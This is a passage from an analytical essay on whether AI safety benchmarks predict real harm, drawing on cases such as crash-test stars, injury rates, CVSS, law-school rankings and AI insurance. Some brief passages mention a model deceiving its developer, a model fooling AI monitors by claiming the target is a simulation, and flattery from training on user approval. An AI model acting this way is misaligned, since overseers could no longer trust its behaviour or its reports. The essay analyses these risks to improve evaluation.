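Yu and colleagues suggest a way to get from scores to risk before anyone has collected incidents. They found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, and that only 36 distinguish levels of severity. A failure rate by itself doesn't show how often users will encounter a problem, because some requests are far more common than others. They therefore calculate

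$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of real requests of that kind}$$

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and take the shares from WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Their main table swaps some of the figures for violence and sexual content, but their appendix has them right:

| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Estimated bad answers per 100,000 requests |
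|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The refusal rates look fairly similar, but the estimated frequencies differ by a factor of about 1,000.

Yu and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying the frequency of a harm by its severity. Their example is a medium-sized chatbot service that might have to pay damages for reproducing copyrighted text. GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate under attack is 0.6% on HarmBench, and about 1% of WildChat requests use known tricks for getting around safeguards. They estimate from the ratio of lawsuits to takedown notices that 0.2% of infringements lead to a lawsuit. Multiplying these rates by 3.65 million requests a year and typical damages of $31,591 gives expected damages of about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000.

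They present this as an illustration, and several of the inputs are weak. The 1% covers attempts to obtain anything forbidden, not just copyrighted text. The typical award is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to very large awards. An expected cost requires the ordinary average. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the ordinary average is about 13 times as high, which would bring the estimate close to $180,000.

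Their example on teenagers' mental health shows how much exposure can matter. In conversations about suicide attempts, one model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic each gave inadequate answers in 12.5% of cases. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for OpenAI's model, because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A health agency might reasonably start with ChatGPT, but a parent choosing between the two shouldn't conclude that it is 14 times as dangerous.

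The method assumes that a model fails on real requests as often as on test prompts of the same kind, which is doubtful. OpenAI used a different method to forecast real use from its test scores, and some forecasts were off by more than a factor of ten. Yu and colleagues have not compared their estimates with incidents. A developer could still register such an estimate before a release and compare it with its own logs afterward.

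### Using one agent test to predict another

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking AI agents by "predictive validity" instead of average score. In the paper, the term means how well an agent's rank on one set of tasks predicts its rank on another, not how well it predicts harm.

In one competition, 149 teams entered agents for industrial maintenance. Among 20 teams in the planning part, ranks on the public test and a hidden test had a correlation of 0.69. Among 13 teams in the execution part, the correlation was −0.13, with a 95% interval from about −0.64 to 0.45. The 20 planning teams had only eight different public scores, so they can't be ranked precisely on that test.

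Patel and colleagues want developers to try new tasks of the same type, different equipment, and reworded requests. Such changes can have large effects. In one study they cite, an agent solved 84.1% of the tasks about bearings but only 42.7% of those about motors.

These tests measure how well agents do their work, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on incidents, false alarms or how often operators overrule an agent. They therefore overreach in concluding from the competition that aggregate scores don't predict what an operator would see in real use. But their proposal would be a quick first check for a safety score, because there is little point in waiting three years to count agents' incidents if their ranking changes whenever someone rewords the requests.

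### Catastrophes

None of the three designs can validate a score against a catastrophe that has never happened. If 50 models each run for a year without a catastrophe, the true risk could still be as high as about 6% per model per year, at 95% confidence. If a disaster happens once in 1,000 model-years, observing even 48 of them would take 48,000 model-years, and nobody would let a study continue through that many disasters.

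Researchers can study near misses instead, but only those that could have led to the catastrophe in question. In American mines, injuries from handling materials were common but had little to do with the leading causes of death. If the concern is that an agent might attack a power grid, an unauthorized login blocked by a monitor would be a relevant near miss, but researchers would learn very little from a rude reply to a customer. California already requires developers to report one kind of near miss, certain cases in which a model deceives its developer but harms nobody. New York will do the same from January 2027.

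NASA runs the American aviation regulator's well-known system for reporting near misses. Wei and Heim explain that the regulator uses NASA because it doesn't regulate airlines and can promise anonymity. People are more willing to admit a mistake to an agency that can't fine them. Such reports are useful for finding causes, but they are a poor way to compare rates because a company with honest staff will report more. Automatic records of blocked actions would be better for validating a score.

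Evaluators can also gather evidence by testing each step that a catastrophe would require: whether a model has the skills to carry out an attack, whether it tries when provoked, and whether the monitors catch it. Suppose an attack must get past three barriers that each fail 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the attack succeeds once in a million attempts. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single cause disables all three, the risk is about 1,000 times as high. A model that can convince one AI monitor that the target is only a simulation might convince the other two as well, so evaluators need to test the barriers together.

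## Why the scores spread: what the cases share and where they differ

None of the scores in the eight cases had passed a study of the kind just described when people began to rely on it. The table shows how each score came to matter and what happened when somebody checked it.

| Score | Who promoted it | What made it count | Outcome data | What testing found | Did it change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
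| Net Promoter Score (NPS) | Reichheld and Bain | Fashion, staff pay | Company accounts | Weak link to growth, no better than satisfaction | No, but Bain added a companion measure |
| Recordable injury rate (TRIR) | US regulators defined it, clients spread it | Record-keeping law, contracts, bonuses | Injury and death records | Too noisy to compare small firms, weak link to deaths | No |
| CVSS | FIRST | Payment-card rules, federal orders | Records of attacks | Poor guide to which flaws attackers use, except near the top | Experts revised it; CISA dropped it from its deadlines in 2026 |
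| Euro NCAP stars | European governments | Publicity | Police, hospital and insurance records | Many more stars mean fewer severe injuries | Yes, repeatedly |
| AILuminate | MLCommons | Publicity, citations in standards | None published | No published check against harm | More tests in draft |
| HarmBench and HELM Safety | Academic researchers | Open access, public results | None published | HarmBench mixes several attributes; most of HELM's other refusal tests are too easy | Little; HELM's software is in maintenance mode |
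| Challenging Prompts | OpenAI | OpenAI's launch decisions | Flagged replies in real use | Often wrong about whether misbehavior would rise or fall | OpenAI kept it and added simulation |
| Other pre-release tests | OpenAI and Anthropic | The companies' launch decisions | A few public incidents | Missed the flattery and the severity of the break-ins | Yes, both companies added or promised tests |

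Evidence that a score predicted poorly did little to stop it from spreading. In 2014, Allodi and Massacci published evidence that high CVSS scores were a poor guide to attacks. CISA still tied federal repair deadlines to CVSS in 2019 and kept those deadlines for seven years. Researchers could get outcome data for all four of the older scores, so a shortage of data can't explain why they spread.

Eight hand-picked cases can't show how common the pattern is, though. Scores that never caught on leave little trace, as do scores that a company tested privately and dropped.

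### Why organizations adopt a score

*The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000; first published in 1983) describes three kinds of pressure that make organizations in the same field grow more alike. Coercive pressure comes from regulators or from customers an organization depends on. Mimetic pressure arises when nobody knows what works, so managers imitate firms that seem successful. Normative pressure can come from members of a profession who learn the same methods and take them from job to job.

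The card industry requires shops that accept payment cards to have their systems scanned for flaws with high CVSS scores, whatever the shops' staff think of the score. Companies adopted NPS voluntarily. A manager who is unsure how to measure loyalty can point to the many large companies that use NPS, and will probably get less blame if it fails than if a measure invented in-house does. TRIR began with a legal duty to keep records, but clients chose to use it to select contractors.

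This theory explains how a score can spread without being accurate, but the cases don't prove that copying caused the spread. Companies may have chosen NPS independently because it is cheap and easy to explain. Adoption dates would help settle this. If copying matters, firms should become more likely to adopt NPS soon after their rivals do, even in industries where it predicts growth poorly.

A single number also lets people compare things that have little in common. In *Commensuration as a Social Process*, Espeland and Stevens (1998) define commensuration as the comparison of different entities according to a common metric and analyze it as a form of power. In these cases, whoever designs the scale has that power, because they decide which strengths can make up for which weaknesses. In HELM Safety's average, doing well on questions about social bias can make up for complying with harmful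 requests. Euro NCAP now mostly prevents such trades by letting a car's weakest stage set its stars, so good crash protection can't make up for bad automatic braking.

Auditors need something they can check. Power's *The Audit Society* (1999, first published in 1997) traces the rise of auditing to political demands for accountability. Organizations responded by making more of their performance formal and auditable, often with harmful side effects. The rule covers the scan because an assessor can easily check whether the scan found a flaw scoring 4.0 or more, but can't check whether criminals will break into the shop next year.

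Power (2021), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, adds that keeping an audit trail shapes the people who keep it, so they go on producing the same kind of account. This may help explain why auditing persists and grows. Power also argues that auditing can add value. The card rule may be an example, because a failed scan gives a shop a reason to fix flaws it would otherwise have ignored, even if the score ranks those flaws badly.

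### Why promoters seldom test a score and users seldom drop it

The people who promote a score gain much more when others adopt it than when someone validates it. Bain earned fees from NPS projects whether or not the score predicted growth. Once most large companies had adopted it, a favorable study would have brought Bain few new clients, and an unfavorable one might have driven away some existing ones.

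Money can't be the whole explanation. FIRST gives CVSS away, yet it didn't use records of attacks to build the score. It did use them for EPSS, so the same promoter can behave differently when good outcome data are available. OpenAI even published the finding that its new simulation failed to beat a naive forecast.

A firm that replaces a score also loses its basis for comparison. A builder that switches from TRIR to high-energy control assessments can't compare this year with last year, or itself with competitors that haven't switched. The first firm to switch loses these comparisons and gets little benefit until others follow, so every firm may wait even if they would all prefer the new measure. Reporting both measures for a few years would reduce the loss. For a small contractor, the lost history is less useful than it seems, since its yearly rates were mostly noise.

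A score is easier to change when one organization controls how people use it. CISA needed only one order to replace its CVSS-based deadlines, and carmakers have to follow when Euro NCAP revises its star ratings. No one controls the use of TRIR this way. The government could redefine a recordable injury, but thousands of clients would still decide for themselves how to choose contractors.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

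In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Soon afterward the psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that the more a number influences social decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. A worker who hides a sprained wrist to protect the site's TRIR makes the rate less accurate, as Goodhart would expect. Hiding the injury also causes the kind of distortion Campbell described, because managers don't learn about the loose step that caused the sprain.

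Suppose three AI developers have 6, 8 and 10 safety engineers. Each engineer who does real safety work adds 1 point to both the model's actual safety and its safety score, so the scores of 6, 8 and 10 match the models' safety exactly. Then buyers start choosing models by score, and the developers discover that an engineer who tunes the model to the test adds 3 points to the score and nothing to safety. The smallest developer moves all 6 engineers to tuning, the middle one moves 4 of its 8, and the largest moves none.

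| Engineers | Score before | Safety before | Score after | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The ranking is now backward, so a study done before buyers cared about the score would mislead them. If all three developers had instead moved half of their engineers, the scores would be 12, 16 and 20 and the safety levels 3, 4 and 5. A buyer could still use the score to pick the safest model, but a regulator who watched the average would think safety had doubled when it had halved.

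Choosing by a score can disappoint even when nobody games the score. Suppose ten contractors with 100 workers each all have a true TRIR of 2. There is about a 77% chance that at least one of them will have no injuries in a given year. A client who hires that contractor for its perfect record should still expect two injuries the next year, as with any of the others.

Neither law holds everywhere. Carmakers had been designing for Euro NCAP's tests for years, and Swedish drivers of five-star cars still suffered fewer severe injuries than drivers of two-star cars. The damage from chasing a score probably depends on how much easier it is to raise the score than to improve the product. To do well in a crash test, a carmaker has to protect the dummy, and most of what protects a dummy also protects a person. But a car salesman can raise an NPS without improving the service, by begging customers for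 a 10.

### What rankings did to law schools

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied these effects in American law schools, which U.S. News & World Report ranks every year. They interviewed more than 200 people, including deans, administrators and students. Schools had moved money toward whatever the ranking formula counted, such as scholarships for applicants with high test scores. Some manipulated their data, for example by giving graduates temporary jobs so that they counted as employed.

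Tighter rules did not end this. GSRA's *engines of anxiety* (2016), an article about the pair's book of the same name, reports that U.S. News and the American Bar Association had toughened the rules on job placement, so that work at a beauty salon no longer counted the same as work at a law firm. Sauder called it "a continual game" because schools kept finding ways around such changes.

The rankings also changed the schools they were supposed to describe. Between 1996 and 2003, a school's rank significantly affected both where applicants chose to study and whom the school admitted. If two schools are equally good but one is ranked a few places higher by chance, stronger applicants prefer that one. Its students' test scores then rise and count in the next ranking, so after a few years it has stronger students than the other school.

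This can mislead anyone trying to validate a score. The first ranking would appear to predict the later difference between the two schools, although it contained no information about them until people acted on it. Patching has the opposite effect on CVSS, making its scores appear less predictive.

The law-school study is good evidence that people reorganize their work around a public number, but weaker evidence that the rankings became less accurate, because nobody agrees on an outcome that would show how good a law school is. Law schools also could not easily avoid being ranked. After Yale and Harvard stopped cooperating in 2022, U.S. News kept ranking them using public data. AI developers can refuse more easily, since some have kept their models out of AILuminate's published results.

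### The case for adopting an imperfect score early

An industry still has good reasons to adopt a score before anyone has validated it. A shared test gives firms a common target and stops each from advertising whichever test it passes. Even a crude test can expose the worst products, as HELM Safety's easy tests still do. Most importantly, researchers can't check a score against outcomes until enough products have one.

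Crash-test stars support this argument. Euro NCAP published its first results without knowing whether stars predicted injuries. Lie and Tingvall tested them five years later, which they couldn't have done if governments had waited for proof. CVSS supports the argument too, though less clearly. Researchers used years of scored flaws to discover how poorly CVSS predicted attacks, and its ratings became one of the inputs to a better score.

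The total recordable incident rate (TRIR) was in use for about fifty years before Hallowell and colleagues tested its statistical validity, although companies already had the necessary data. During that time, BP's leaders took a low rate as a reason not to intervene at Texas City. Standard injury records are useful, and researchers have used similar ones to study deaths in mines. The trouble came from paying bonuses for a low rate and treating it as a sign that a refinery was under control.

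How people use an unproven score therefore matters more than how early they adopt it. If the score turns out to be worthless, a firm that added an inspection because of a bad score has wasted some effort, but cancelling an inspection because of a good score may lead to deaths. An early adopter can protect itself by using the score only to decide where to inspect more closely.

AILuminate is only two years old, so its lack of a validation study is not yet unusual. Euro NCAP went five years without one, and NPS went four before independent researchers tested it. But waiting may not be enough for AILuminate, because a validation study has to compare grades with records of harm. Adoption produces the grades, but chatbots have no equivalent of police crash records.

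### Insurers, buyers and AI

Insurers have often turned a safety test into a standard. Allen's example is American fire codes, which come mainly from private bodies such as the National Fire Protection Association, which fire insurers founded in 1896. A code has no legal force until a state or local government adopts it, but governments almost always do, because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces the codes and set prices accordingly. Car insurers also funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959, whose crash ratings have influenced car design for decades.

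Insurers may also care more than other promoters about whether a test works. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that car insurers want accurate ratings because they pay for crashes, while a verifier that an AI developer hires to check its models loses nothing when a model it approved hurts someone. The article therefore favors requiring developers to carry liability insurance.

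The history of cyber insurance is a serious objection to this argument. Cyber insurers paid claims too, but Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that they had largely failed as private regulators. According to Allen's account of their study, the insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, and their security requirements stayed shallow and unevenly enforced. Paying for losses gives an insurer a reason to want a good test, but the insurer also needs two things that car insurers have: a way to see what its customers are doing and enough similar claims to learn from.

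AI insurers have neither yet. The losses Allen lists run from 812 Canadian dollars, over a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so insurers have no typical claim to base a price on. They often can't tell which models a customer uses. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in a June 2026 analysis that insurers can't evaluate the most advanced models at all, partly because nearly every model does well on the public benchmarks. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

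A few insurers are trying to set standards instead. Beazley's underwriters ask customers structured questions about how they manage AI before covering them, though these could prove as shallow as those in cyber insurance. Munich Re agrees with a customer on a target accuracy or error rate for an AI system and pays if the system does worse in use, so it loses money when a test result doesn't hold up. The contract covers performance rather than harm, but no other AI score in these cases has a comparable penalty for being wrong.

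The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco startup, has raised $40 million for a security and reliability standard for AI agents that it backs with its own insurance (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*). It writes coverage of up to $50 million per customer. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes many startups entering this market while major insurers pull back. AIUC benefits when its standard is adopted, as promoters usually do, but unlike Bain it has to pay if the standard misses an expensive problem. There have been few claims so far, so it may take years to learn whether the standard misses such problems.

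*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes that the leading developers insure one another through a mutual company. The company would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool safety research. Developers would then have a financial reason to care whether a rival's tests work. But they would also write the standards they have to meet, and Trout and Kvist work for AIUC, which sells AI insurance.

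Companies that buy AI have their own reason to want a simple grade, because much of the cost of an accident can fall on them. OpenAI's standard business terms, for example, cap what it owes a customer at the fees paid over the previous twelve months, and other developers offer similar terms. A purchasing manager would probably welcome something like MLCommons' planned risk label to put on file, though this is only an inference from the manager's incentives.

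Other parts of the pattern have already appeared in AI. The EU AI Act names benchmarks among its criteria for systemic risk, which is coercive pressure in DiMaggio and Powell's sense. Companies often report the same single bias test, BBQ, when they release a model, which looks like copying but could also be convenience. The clearest example of Goodhart's law is the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI trained and then judged partly on users' approval. None of the eight cases includes direct evidence that a developer tuned a model to raise a published safety grade. The fear that developers will do so once buyers choose by grade is based on what happened with car salesmen, injury records and law schools.

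The AI industry may find it easier to abandon a bad safety score than the construction industry has. Companies keep using TRIR partly because they have decades of figures to compare. AI developers replace their models quickly, so losing five years of grades for models that nobody uses anymore would matter little. That would change if a grade were written into laws and insurance policies, which people revise much more slowly than they replace models.
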